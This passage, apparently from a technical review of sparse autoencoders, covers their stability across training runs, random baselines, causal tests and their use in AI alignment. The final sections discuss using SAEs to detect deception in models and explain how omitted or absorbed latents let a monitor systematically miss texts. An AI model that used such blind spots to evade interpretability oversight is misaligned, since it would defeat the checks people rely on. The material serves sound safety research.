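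As SAEs get wider, the fraction of latents they share falls, but the number they share rises, from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856 in the Gemini SAEs. Paulo and Belrose's claim that SAEs diverge as they grow is therefore consistent with Peng and colleagues' claim that larger SAEs find more stable features. The falling fraction is a concern for researchers who want a complete list, but less of one for those who need only a few reliable latents, because the number of shared latents still grows.

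Ghosh and colleagues show how much measured agreement can depend on the matching rule. Two latents may be each other's best match in both encoder and decoder and still be only moderately similar. Counting all latents that have the same partner in both therefore gives higher agreement than also requiring a similarity of 0.7.

Feature frequency explains another part of the disagreement. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. An average over all latents gives rare and common latents equal weight, so an SAE with many rare latents will have a lower average similarity. Paulo and Belrose found the same general pattern, but many of their unmatched latents fired more often than the latents present in all nine SAEs, so rarity cannot explain why those latents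 were unmatched.

The studies also differ on which type of SAE is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia-160M. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many latents that rarely fired, which lowered their average agreement. Song and colleagues also tuned every type for agreement. Neither ranking is reliable without a comparison on the same layers, widths and settings.

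Some disagreement may come from comparing latents one at a time. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues reporting that latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur between runs. For example, if a network represents the months as a circle, the latents of two SAEs might lie at different points on it. Few latents would match, even though both sets span the same plane.

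## Comparison with random baselines

A null test runs the whole evaluation procedure where there is nothing to find, or where the SAE has learned nothing. A score is evidence of true features only if it clearly exceeds the null test's result. For example, suppose a latent's written description correctly predicts, for 90% of texts, whether the latent fires. If the same procedure yields 88% on a network that has learned nothing, most of the score must come from something other than the SAE finding the network's features.

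Researchers have built such tests by randomising the network's weights or by randomising part of the SAE.

### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using each model in its trained state and in three random versions. The first version had the weights Pythia started training with. The second replaced each trained weight matrix with random values of the same mean and variance. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. As a control, they also used the trained model with its embeddings replaced by fresh noise at every token, so that the same word had a different embedding each time it appeared.

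A language model described 100 latents sampled from each SAE, based on texts that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether the latent fires on marked tokens in other texts. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar for both versions. In the smallest models, the trained version had a clearer lead, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that description scores separate trained from random one-layer models.

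Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained models from random ones at every size by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. This spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models, because their latents tended to fire on a single word, such as "trainers" or "papers". Some latents in the trained models fired on varied tokens and still matched their descriptions, as we would expect from a more abstract concept. The noise control's latents also had a wide spread, but their descriptions were poor, so a wide spread alone is weak evidence that a latent represents an abstract concept.

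A random network still carries information about its input, because every token has a fixed embedding and random layers transform it without erasing it. If the input is a sparse sum $Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which has the same sparse strengths $z$ along new directions. A latent for "trainers" may therefore describe the activations correctly even though the network has learned nothing about trainers. Random layers may also add structure. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, the output was almost as easy to describe sparsely as the output for data built from sparse features. They leave open which effect explains their main result, and they do not claim that SAEs capture nothing beyond what a random network contains.

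In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a commenter reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the method for describing latents. The "dead salmon" refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. The researchers' explanation is plausible because a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe, and an average score counts it as much as a latent for an abstract concept.

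*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on GPT-2 and also measured agreement between seeds. It called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other training runs contained a latent with a similarity of 0.7 or more. On the trained GPT-2, 52% of latents were stable. On a random GPT-2, far fewer were stable across a wide range of similarity thresholds, yet descriptions of the latents could still score highly. Agreement between seeds therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which description scores failed to do. The latents for the random network may still have been meaningful. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had 16,384 latents, so each run may have covered a different selection of tokens.

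### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the network trained and randomised part of the SAE instead. Their three baselines are:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Softly frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, and the SAE learns only its thresholds and its decoder.

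They trained these baselines alongside ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B (73,728 latents) and one layer of Llama 3 8B (131,072 latents). The published summary takes its scores from two different baselines, both compared with a fully trained BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma with an L0 of 160. The softly frozen decoder scored 0.87 on interpretability (0.88 in the body of the paper), compared with the SAE's 0.90, and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with the SAE's 0.72. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with the SAE's 0.72.

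No single baseline came this close on all the tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Softly frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Every baseline has also learned something. Both versions with a restricted decoder have an encoder that can learn freely, and the encoder determines when latents fire, which sparse probing and interpretability scores depend on. The frozen decoder in the table also started with random directions that matched the covariance of real activations, so it contained some information about the data before training. It explained 57% of the variance, compared with 43% when the directions were uniformly random.

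The frozen encoder is the strictest test of interpretability, because its latents respond to random directions. Only about 30% of them scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. This gap is far larger than the one in the summary. Still, even random directions produced some well-described latents, including one for words about kindness and other good qualities in people.

The causal editing results outside layer 12 provide little evidence about SAEs. The score averages how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves other attributes alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 on layer 19 of Gemma and 0.533 on Llama. One Llama baseline scored 0.485 even though it had collapsed completely, with zero explained variance and chance-level probing accuracy. The baselines came close to the trained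 SAEs on these layers because the trained SAEs could hardly edit anything.

### How far a softly frozen direction can move

A latent that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, so one that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. With 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the one nearest to a given feature typically starts at a similarity of about 0.09 and can reach 0.67. At 0.67, the latent adds a good deal of the feature to the reconstruction, and its encoder can learn to fire when the feature is present. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the baseline cannot have found meaningful directions, because they calculate that the chance of any latent starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature is below one in $10^{315}$. That calculation rules out a latent pointing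 exactly along the feature, but it doesn't rule out this partial alignment.

Tighter limits give a better idea of how much this freedom matters:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest similarity with a given feature | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | about 0.67 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | about 0.51 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
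| 0.95 | about 0.39 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

Giving the decoder less freedom to learn its directions lowers all three scores, so some of the baseline's success came from learning better directions. At 0.95, however, the baseline keeps most of its lead over an edit that does nothing, and learned decoder directions can explain only a little of the remaining lead.

### Weak tests or weak SAEs

If partly random SAEs score almost as well as trained ones, the trained ones may have learned little. Korznikov and colleagues have some evidence for this. After 5% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder directions were still close to where they had started. The researchers suspect that SAEs improve mainly through small adjustments to a random dictionary.

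Agreement between seeds is hard to reconcile with that suspicion. If two directions started independently and each turned 37 degrees towards the same feature, their similarity would be at most about 0.45. Paulo and Belrose found that 30% of the latents in two Llama 3 8B SAEs, about as wide as Korznikov and colleagues', matched with a similarity of 0.7 or above. Many latents must therefore move much further than the softly frozen decoder allows, towards directions that the random start does not determine.

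The tests themselves are probably a larger part of the problem. Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Tests can also score near their maximum before an SAE recovers the true features well. On synthetic data, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that sparse probes, classifiers using 16 latents, detected single features with over 99% accuracy for nearly every trained SAE, although the SAEs' MCC with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing is therefore insensitive, but it still tended to rank better dictionaries higher, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for features that the SAEs had room to represent.

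Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs. They compared fully trained SAEs with five versions of the baselines, for two SAE types and three layers. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on one-latent probing in 21 and on editing in 20, so even saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is a strong claim. With only three training runs per SAE, the remaining comparisons could easily have missed a real difference.

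### Reporting the margin

A score is easier to interpret as a margin over its baseline:

$$\Delta = S_{\text{SAE}} - S_{\text{baseline}}$$

For one-latent probing on layer 12, the SAE scores 0.721 and the frozen decoder scores 0.692, a margin of 0.029. If we treat the training runs as independent, the 95% interval for this margin is about −0.03 to 0.08. For editing, the SAE's margin over the softly frozen decoder is −0.008, with an interval of about −0.11 to 0.09. Neither result shows that the SAE beats the baseline or that the two are equal.

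Near the top of a scale, it also helps to divide the margin by the most that any method could gain over the baseline:

$$\frac{S_{\text{SAE}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\max} - S_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The trained SAE eliminated 9% of the baseline's errors when probing with one latent and 26% when probing with five. The second reduction is easy to overlook because the raw difference is 0.052.

Baselines vary between networks too. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw dimensions, without an SAE, and repeats the search on random versions of each model:

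| Model | Trained | Random weights | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 0.165 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0.193 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0.160 |

Mistral has the highest score but Qwen has the largest margin, and Mistral's lead over Gemma almost disappears.

The margin also depends on whether the test uses one latent or many. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used an SAE to study predictions about clinical trials. When it chose the best single latent for each attribute of a trial, the average F1 was 0.399, compared with 0.221 for random directions, a margin of 0.18 (interval 0.14 to 0.22). When it trained a classifier on the dictionary to predict whether a trial would be completed, the SAE's margin was only 1.8 percentage points, and the interval included zero. A classifier can combine many random directions to recover information that none of them isolates, so tests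 that allow this reveal little about individual latents.

A random baseline can match even a large SAE effect. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect how fine-tuning changes a model's activations, and found a change 15.9 standard deviations above run-to-run noise. A random encoder of the same width and sparsity gave 16.9 standard deviations on a closely related measure. The paper therefore does not attribute the detection to the SAE's features, though it tried only one random dictionary.

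For new SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data with the same settings, using several seeds where possible, and interpreting the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each test. Researchers should also choose the baseline for each test in advance, because picking the highest or lowest of several noisy baselines afterwards makes the SAE look worse or better than it is.

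A sparse autoencoder can beat a random baseline by a large margin and still have the systematic errors. For example, the composed dictionary in the three-feature example would beat a random dictionary on most tests, even though it is missing a feature.

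## Whether the network computes with the features found

SAE training does not depend on what later layers do, so a latent can match a human concept, beat a random baseline and recur in every training run even if the network never uses the quantity it measures. Some interpretability researchers therefore distinguish features of the activations, which describe statistical structure in a layer, from features of the model, which are the variables the model computes with. They argue that decomposing each layer in isolation is likely to yield features of the activations.

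One kind of feature comes from searching for the description of the activations that takes the fewest bits. The other comes from searching for the description that makes the network's computation simplest when drawn as a graph, with features as nodes and their influences on each other as edges. The two searches are not guaranteed to find the same features.

### How the two kinds of feature come apart

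Activations can contain structure that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network receives two numbers and treats them independently, but in the training data the pairs always lie on a complicated curve. The activations will also contain the curve, and an SAE may have latents for segments of the curve, even though no later step depends on the curve. Text has so many such regularities that a finite network can't learn to use them all.

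Even where the network uses a curve, it may divide the curve differently from the SAE. An SAE might cover the curve with 500 latents, each for an equally short segment, while the network uses 100 directions, closely spaced where small differences matter and far apart elsewhere. The activations alone do not show where small differences matter.

An SAE may also learn combinations of the features a network uses. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. Four latents could stand for the two colours and two shapes, with two active per object, or for the four combinations, with one active. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations here, as in Till's example, but not always. If three colours and three shapes are present at once, six latents are active when each colour and shape has its own latent, and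 nine are active when latents fire on every combination present. In either case, the sparser description may not be the one the network uses.

Finally, some directions are by-products of a calculation. Suppose two neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the next layer adds them to get $|x|$. Every activation vector lies on one of two perpendicular axes, so an SAE with one latent for positive numbers and one for negative numbers reconstructs them perfectly. But the next layer uses only the component along $(1,1)$, which is the same for 5 and −5. That direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each latent. In a layer that computes thousands of functions with overlapping groups of neurons, such by-products could be common and hard to recognise.

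Defenders of SAEs reply that a dictionary only has to translate the network's representations into terms people understand. "Red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red in the example, so a researcher can work out the effect of redness from the two latents. Defenders also say that researchers can check which latents affect the output and discard structure that the network doesn't use.

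The critics answer that the same defence would work for raw neurons, which contain all the information in a layer. The SAE was supposed to work out which combinations of neurons matter. If researchers need information about later layers to regroup the latents, the activations alone were not enough to find those combinations. This seems right in principle, but it leaves open how much regrouping real SAEs need. An SAE that needs only a little would still be far more useful than a list of neurons.

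### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

A thought experiment from the same debate goes further, and suggests that no single dictionary may match the network. A language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional part of its activation space. The axes of this space are attributes such as size and furriness, which we can take to be perpendicular. Let $f_i$ be the direction of animal $i$ and $g_j$ the direction of attribute $j$. When the model processes a text about an animal, this part of its activations is

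$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} s_j g_j$$

Both sums are exact. For an elephant, the first has a single term of strength 1, and the second has about 50 terms, each typically around $1/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.14$ in size.

Suppose one part of the network looks up facts about elephants by reading the direction $f_{\text{elephant}}$. Another reads furriness to work out whether an animal might trigger someone's allergy, and a third reads size, for houses and economies as well as animals. In a graph with animals as nodes, the elephant lookup has one connection and the allergy calculation has up to 1,000. In a graph with attributes as nodes, the elephant lookup has 50 connections and the allergy calculation has one.

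An SAE with enough latents for every animal would favour the animal dictionary because its L1 penalty is lower. If all directions have length one, the penalty for an elephant is 1 with the animal dictionary and about 7 with the attribute dictionary. An SAE with only 50 latents for this space would need directions that span it, such as the attributes, to reconstruct everything. The SAE's width and penalty would thus determine which description it finds, even though the network uses both.

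Putting all 1,050 directions in one dictionary doesn't help, because each sum already equals the whole activation and adding the two gives twice the activation. We could halve every strength, but then the elephant latent would fire at 0.5 instead of 1, and half of the elephant lookup's input would come from attribute latents.

The elephant lookup depends on one particular mixture of attributes, which a list of 50 attributes would not show. This is true even though this network can't represent an elephant apart from its properties, which could be taken to mean that the attributes must be the real features. That argument also fails if we give the animals another 50 dimensions, in which their directions are random. Each animal's representation then has a part that its attributes don't determine, while other parts of the network still read size and furriness from the representation.

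*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into linear representation, where the activations embed features linearly, and linear accessibility, where a linear readout can decode them. In the animals example, all 1,050 features are accessible, at least approximately, but the activations are not their sum. A successful linear probe for size therefore doesn't imply that a correct dictionary contains a size latent.

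The example shows that such a network is possible. Finding out how often language models work this way requires examining what information later layers use.

### What an intervention can establish

Researchers can test whether the network uses a latent by ablating it (setting it to zero), as in the spelling test. If latent $j$ has strength $z_j$ and decoder direction $d_j$, the activation $x$ becomes

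$$x' = x - z_j d_j$$

An edit gives the latent a different value, often its value on another input. Suppose a model is calculating (4 + 5) × 2, and a latent supposedly holds the sum in brackets. If we give that latent its value from (1 + 2) × 7, the answer should change from 18 to 6. This is much more specific than predicting only that the answer will get worse.

To support a latent's label, the effect of changing that latent should be larger than the effect of changing other equally active latents, appear in the outputs expected from the label, and hold on new prompts. The comparison with other latents matters because SAEs with partly random directions scored about as well as trained ones on one test of causal editing.

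Even if ablating a latent has a large and specific effect, the network may not compute with that latent as a unit. In the $|x|$ example, ablating the latent for positive numbers changes the output for 5 from 5 to 0, so the latent passes the ablation test. But replacing the activation for 5 with the activation for −5 leaves the output unchanged, so the next layer does not use the distinction between the two latents. The ablation test alone would have missed this.

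### Large effects without a fixed direction

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested whether latents have an effect and whether that effect is the same each time. They used SAEs with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and gave the model four tasks that depend on the prompt. It had to copy the word that followed an earlier random sequence, apply arbitrary labels to groups of words, complete rules about invented categories, and translate words after a few examples.

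For each task, they selected latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples and recurred across different prompts. They then ablated the whole set at the last position before the answer. As a control, they ablated equally large sets of other latents with similar frequency and strength, 20 times per task. The model had answered every example correctly beforehand. For the TopK SAE, the results were:

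| Task | Latents removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without control latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Labelling | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Invented rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Removing the selected latents also had a larger effect than removing the controls in the ReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, though the gap was as small as 2.6 percentage points for copying with the ReLU SAE. Because the researchers removed all the latents in a set at once, the results don't show that every selected latent was necessary.

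Next, they ablated latents one at a time and recorded the change in the model's scores for every possible next token. For this test they ran the network on the SAE's reconstruction both with and without the latent, so that reconstruction error could not account for the difference. If $v_i$ is the change in context $i$, rescaled to length one, the consistency of a latent's effect over $n$ contexts is

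$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

A latent that always pushes the scores in the same direction has a $C$ of 1. Of the 239 latents selected for the four tasks across all three SAEs, only three had effects in a single consistent direction. Another three had effects confined to a few dimensions, and 74 had diffuse or high-dimensional effects. The remaining 159 fitted none of the method's patterns.

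A low $C$ is weaker evidence against a latent than it may seem, because $C$ measures effects on the final output and the latent may be an intermediate step. Suppose a latent stands for "repeat the word that came next last time". It should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. If it promotes $m$ different words equally often, and the changes for different words are perpendicular, $C$ will be about $1/m$, or 0.001 for a thousand words, even if the network really uses the latent.

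Latents for facts should be more consistent. Hoang and colleagues also examined latents that a learned mask had selected because they change which country the model assigns to a city. Of the 10,632 latents with enough usable contexts, 25 had a single consistent direction. Some kind of low-dimensional structure was more common, occurring in 14% of the ReLU latents, 36% of the TopK latents and 30% of the Matryoshka latents. Ablating a latent for France might promote other countries in one sentence and other languages in another, so a latent with several directions is not necessarily an error.

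The results are evidence against assuming that a latent with a clear label and a large effect will change the output in the same way in every context. They come from one layer of one small model, with at most 64 contexts for each latent. They don't show whether another dictionary would give more consistent effects, the comparison that would bear most directly on the SAE's errors.

### Matching directions that never fire

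In July 2026, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* ran causal tests on the toy network described earlier, which compressed 32 known features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. For each of the 22, the study found the SAE latent with the most similar decoder direction, gave the network an input containing only that feature, and ablated the latent.

In a poor SAE with 13 active latents per input, 17 of the 22 matched latents (77%) had no effect because they never fired when their feature was present. In a good SAE with four active latents per input, the same was true of two of the 22 (9%).

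The paper's abstract describes the 77% as a share of features that passed a similarity threshold of 0.9. That can't be right for most of them, because this SAE recovered only about 11% of the features (two or three out of 22) at that threshold. The paper names only one silent latent that passed, with a similarity of 0.92. When the author retrained both SAEs with stricter reproducibility controls, 18 features passed in the poor SAE, and the latents for three of them (17%) were silent. The good SAE again had two silent latents out of 22.

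Both silent matches in the good SAE had a similarity above 0.999. The toy network had stored some features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the study's matching rule ignored sign, so it matched a latent to the feature directly opposite its own. A latent can't fire at a negative strength, so it was silent whenever the matched feature occurred. Another latent with a slightly lower similarity might have represented that feature correctly. Forcing the matched latent to a negative value selectively raised the right output, but the SAE would never produce such a value.

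Neither pair would count as a match if the scoring rule took the sign into account, so the 9% largely reflects that rule. The study is also very small, with one training run per SAE in the final audit. Its check on a published SAE for GPT-2 covered 83 concepts. Seven passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven had a silent latent.

Among latents that did fire, similarity correlated with how selectively ablating the latent affected the right feature. The correlation was 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one, so similarity was less informative in the SAE that more needed checking. Counting how often a latent fires when its feature is present takes little computation and would have caught every matched latent that did not fire.

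### What the reconstruction leaves out

Causal tests of latents can't reveal a feature that has no latent. Such a feature ends up in the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, along with any errors in reconstructing the features that do have latents. Researchers can measure how much the reconstruction error affects the network by replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ when they run it.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstructions and compared the effect with that of random errors of the same size. The SAE's errors changed the model's predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much, depending on the layer. Explained variance is the same for both kinds of error because it depends only on their size.

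However, a random error is a weak baseline because most of it can fall in dimensions that barely affect the network's predictions. Suppose the predictions depended on only 77 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. About 10% of a random error's squared length would fall in those dimensions, but for an error made of real features, the share could be nearly all of it. Later that year, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim used random errors that better matched the statistics of real activations, and the SAE's errors no longer looked unusually harmful. The SAE still discards information that the network uses, but Gurnee's result is not good evidence that this loss is especially damaging.

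Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the SAE's error vector. Features missing from the SAE would produce this pattern, because a linear function can pick out a feature's direction and return its contribution. Shrinkage could also contribute, since it leaves part of each active latent's contribution in the error. The rest of the error seemed to contain fewer missing features, so the SAE itself may introduce some of it. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstructed the same inputs poorly.

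The reconstruction error also complicates ablation. If a researcher keeps the error, it may still contain part of the concept that the latent represents, and the test would then understate the concept's importance. If the researcher leaves it out, the network is running on altered activations even before the ablation, and may respond differently from the original network.

### Training a dictionary on what the network does

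If activations alone don't identify the network's variables, training can include what the network does with them. An end-to-end SAE replaces the layer's activations with its reconstruction during training and compares the network's final predictions. With $y$ as the original predictions and $\hat{y}$ as those made from the reconstruction, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y \,\Vert\, \hat{y}) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

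where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. The SAE no longer has to reconstruct structure that doesn't affect the output.

The new loss solves the $|x|$ example. A single latent along $(1,1)$ preserves the sum of the two neurons, and therefore the output, with an L1 penalty of $0.71|x|$, compared with $|x|$ for separate latents for positive and negative numbers. An ordinary SAE would not learn the single latent because it reconstructs the individual neurons badly. But the new loss does not solve the example of colours and shapes, because a latent for blue squares still preserves the output and has a lower penalty than separate latents for blue and square.

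An end-to-end SAE may also produce the right output through unusual computations in the later layers. Braun and colleagues therefore tested a version that must also preserve later activations. This version used two latents where an ordinary SAE used 593. Their end-to-end SAEs needed fewer active latents to preserve the model's performance, which is good evidence that these SAEs omit structure the network doesn't use, but weaker evidence that the remaining latents are the network's variables. Lee and Heimersheim found that the directions of end-to-end latents did not affect GPT-2's output more strongly than those of ordinary SAE latents.

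Transcoders describe a layer's calculation instead of a set of activations. A transcoder takes a layer's input and predicts the layer's output using a few active latents. Its encoder shows what each latent responds to, and its decoder shows what each latent adds to the predicted output. In the $|x|$ example, a transcoder needs separate latents for positive and negative numbers, but both produce the same output, so a researcher can see that the layer discards the sign.

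The transcoder still has a sparsity penalty, so it can learn combinations of features. It can also preserve structure that the network doesn't use. If a layer only rotates the curve that the network ignores, a transcoder may have latents for segments of the curve in both the layer's input and its output. A crosscoder, which uses one set of latents for several layers, has the same weakness. These methods make the connections between latents easier to trace, but the connected latents can still represent combinations.

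Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. The aim is for the network to need only a few components to produce the right output for each input. Using all the weights as a single component would meet both requirements, so the method also favours simple components.

This approach fits the animals example better than any dictionary of activations. One component could read the elephant direction and another could read size, without the two having to be terms in the same sum. Researchers could then infer the network's features from the directions its components read and write. An early version, published in 2025, recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, including some spread across layers. It took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings, but a later version reduced both problems. The toy results are the most direct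 evidence that any of these methods finds the variables a network computes with. However, success in toy networks doesn't guarantee success in a language model, where nobody can compare the components with a known answer. The components found also depend on how the method defines a simple component, much as an SAE's latents depend on its sparsity penalty.

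## Whether alignment needs an accurate account of a model's concepts

Errors in a dictionary matter only if someone relies on it. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, would need the most accuracy from it. They argue that a claim such as "this model does not intend to deceive its users" refers to the model's own concepts, so researchers have to translate those concepts into ours to check it. If they use a dictionary with systematic errors, the translation can be wrong without any visible sign, because a dictionary with missing entries looks just like a complete one.

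### Translating between two sets of concepts

Alignment researchers worked on the first two steps before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a hypothetical AI with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond has a precise definition, carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, so the example avoids the difficulty of defining human values. Suppose the programmers write the goal while the AI's model of the world treats atoms as basic. If the AI then discovers nuclear physics, its new model contains protons and neutrons, and the atoms in the goal's definition are no longer basic. The programmers need the goal to pick out the same material as before.

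John Wentworth's pointers problem starts from human concepts. People care about things in their own model of the world, such as whether a friend is happy, and not only about what they can observe. An AI acting on their behalf has to find what corresponds to these things in its own model, which may contain no close match.

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the AI may represent that the diamond is gone even though the footage looks normal. Researchers could use cases where people know the answer to train a "reporter" that reads the AI's activations and says whether the diamond is still there. But a reporter could fit those cases equally well by reporting what the AI knows (a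 direct translator) or what a person watching the footage would believe (a human simulator). A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* points out that preferring the simpler reporter could rule out the direct translator, which may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated predictor.

This problem can also affect SAEs. Although they aren't trained on human answers, people still have to label their latents, and the labels can be ambiguous in the same way. A latent that fires on every checked text in which the diamond is safe might mean "the diamond is safe" or "the diamond looks safe on camera". To tell which meaning is right, researchers need cases where they know that appearances are misleading.

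How much of the account has to be accurate depends on the claim. Researchers need only one reliable latent or direction to show that a model represents that it is being tested, but to show that it has no plan to deceive anyone, they have to rule out every place where such a plan could be represented.

### Listing every feature

Enumerative safety is the proposal to list all of a network's features and use the list to rule out dangerous behaviour. Its appeal is that a complete list would also cover dangers that nobody thought to test for.

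The simplest version of the proposal, checking that the list contains no deception feature, would not work because a model that understands novels and fraud trials has to represent deception. Supporters therefore suggest showing only that no deception feature takes part in particular calculations, such as those that determine what the model tells its users. To show this, researchers need the complete set of deception features and an account of how later layers use them.

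Current SAEs are far from complete. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Nobody knows how much of this loss comes from missing features.

An incomplete list can still provide some evidence. Let $p$ be the probability, before a search, that the model has a dangerous feature, and let $s$ be the probability that the search would find the feature if it existed. If the search finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the probability becomes

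$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

With $p = 10\%$, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability to 5.3% if $s$ is 50%, to 1.1% if $s$ is 90%, and to 0.11% if $s$ is 99%.

A commenter on Stephen Casper's *EIS XIII* (2024), a critical review of Anthropic's SAE research, doubts that this approach can yield more than "a bit or two of evidence" about deception without much more precise results. Each bit halves the odds, so two bits cut them to a quarter, which corresponds to an $s$ of 75%.

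The relevant $s$ is the one for the feature researchers are looking for, which may be rare. In the long-tailed synthetic data described earlier, the best SAE recovered 43% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. For a feature in the rarer half, $s$ would be close to zero, and researchers would learn almost nothing from an unsuccessful search.

### Which error harms which use

Omission is the main threat to a claim that a model lacks a concept, because the autoencoder may have no latent for a concept the model does represent. Absorption does the most harm to detectors. For example, a general latent for weapon-making instructions may not fire on texts about nerve agents because a more specific latent has taken over its direction. A monitor that uses only the general latent would miss those texts.

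Reading more text does not help the monitor, because these misses are systematic. If a latent missed 30% of relevant passages at random, the monitor would miss a text with five relevant passages only about 0.2% of the time. But if the latent does not activate on certain subjects, and those subjects make up 30% of relevant texts, the monitor will miss all of those texts, regardless of their length.

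Absorption does less harm to the general latent's decoder direction. In the earlier parent-and-child example, that direction is still $e_1$. Its inner product with the activation $e_1 + e_2$ is 1, so a monitor that used it as a linear probe would detect the parent. In a real network, other features overlap with the direction, so the monitor would need a threshold and would sometimes raise false alarms.

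A latent that fires only weakly on relevant text also makes a poor detector. Another commenter on *EIS XIII* examined a latent that Anthropic labelled as representing an advanced AI becoming uncontrollable and threatening humanity. Some of the texts that activated it least were clearly about this subject, so a detector with a threshold much above zero would miss them. The commenter picked the example by hand, so it does not show how common such cases are.

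Composed latents mainly make the list of latents longer. A comment on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* suggests that failing to learn the original features may not be so bad if the latents can still represent all the feature directions. But the longer list can be a serious practical problem. If a model represents five attributes with ten possible values each, 50 latents could cover the values separately, but covering every combination would take 100,000.

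Besides displacing rare features, composed latents can do more direct harm if their labels mention only the more obvious part of the combination. For example, a deceptive intention that occurred only in conversations about money could end up in a latent labelled "money".

Hedging matters most when researchers edit a model. The hedged latent in the earlier example pointed 17 degrees away from its parent feature. A researcher who strengthens the parent by one unit along that direction also unintentionally adds about 0.3 units of the child.

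### SAEs for rare safety concepts

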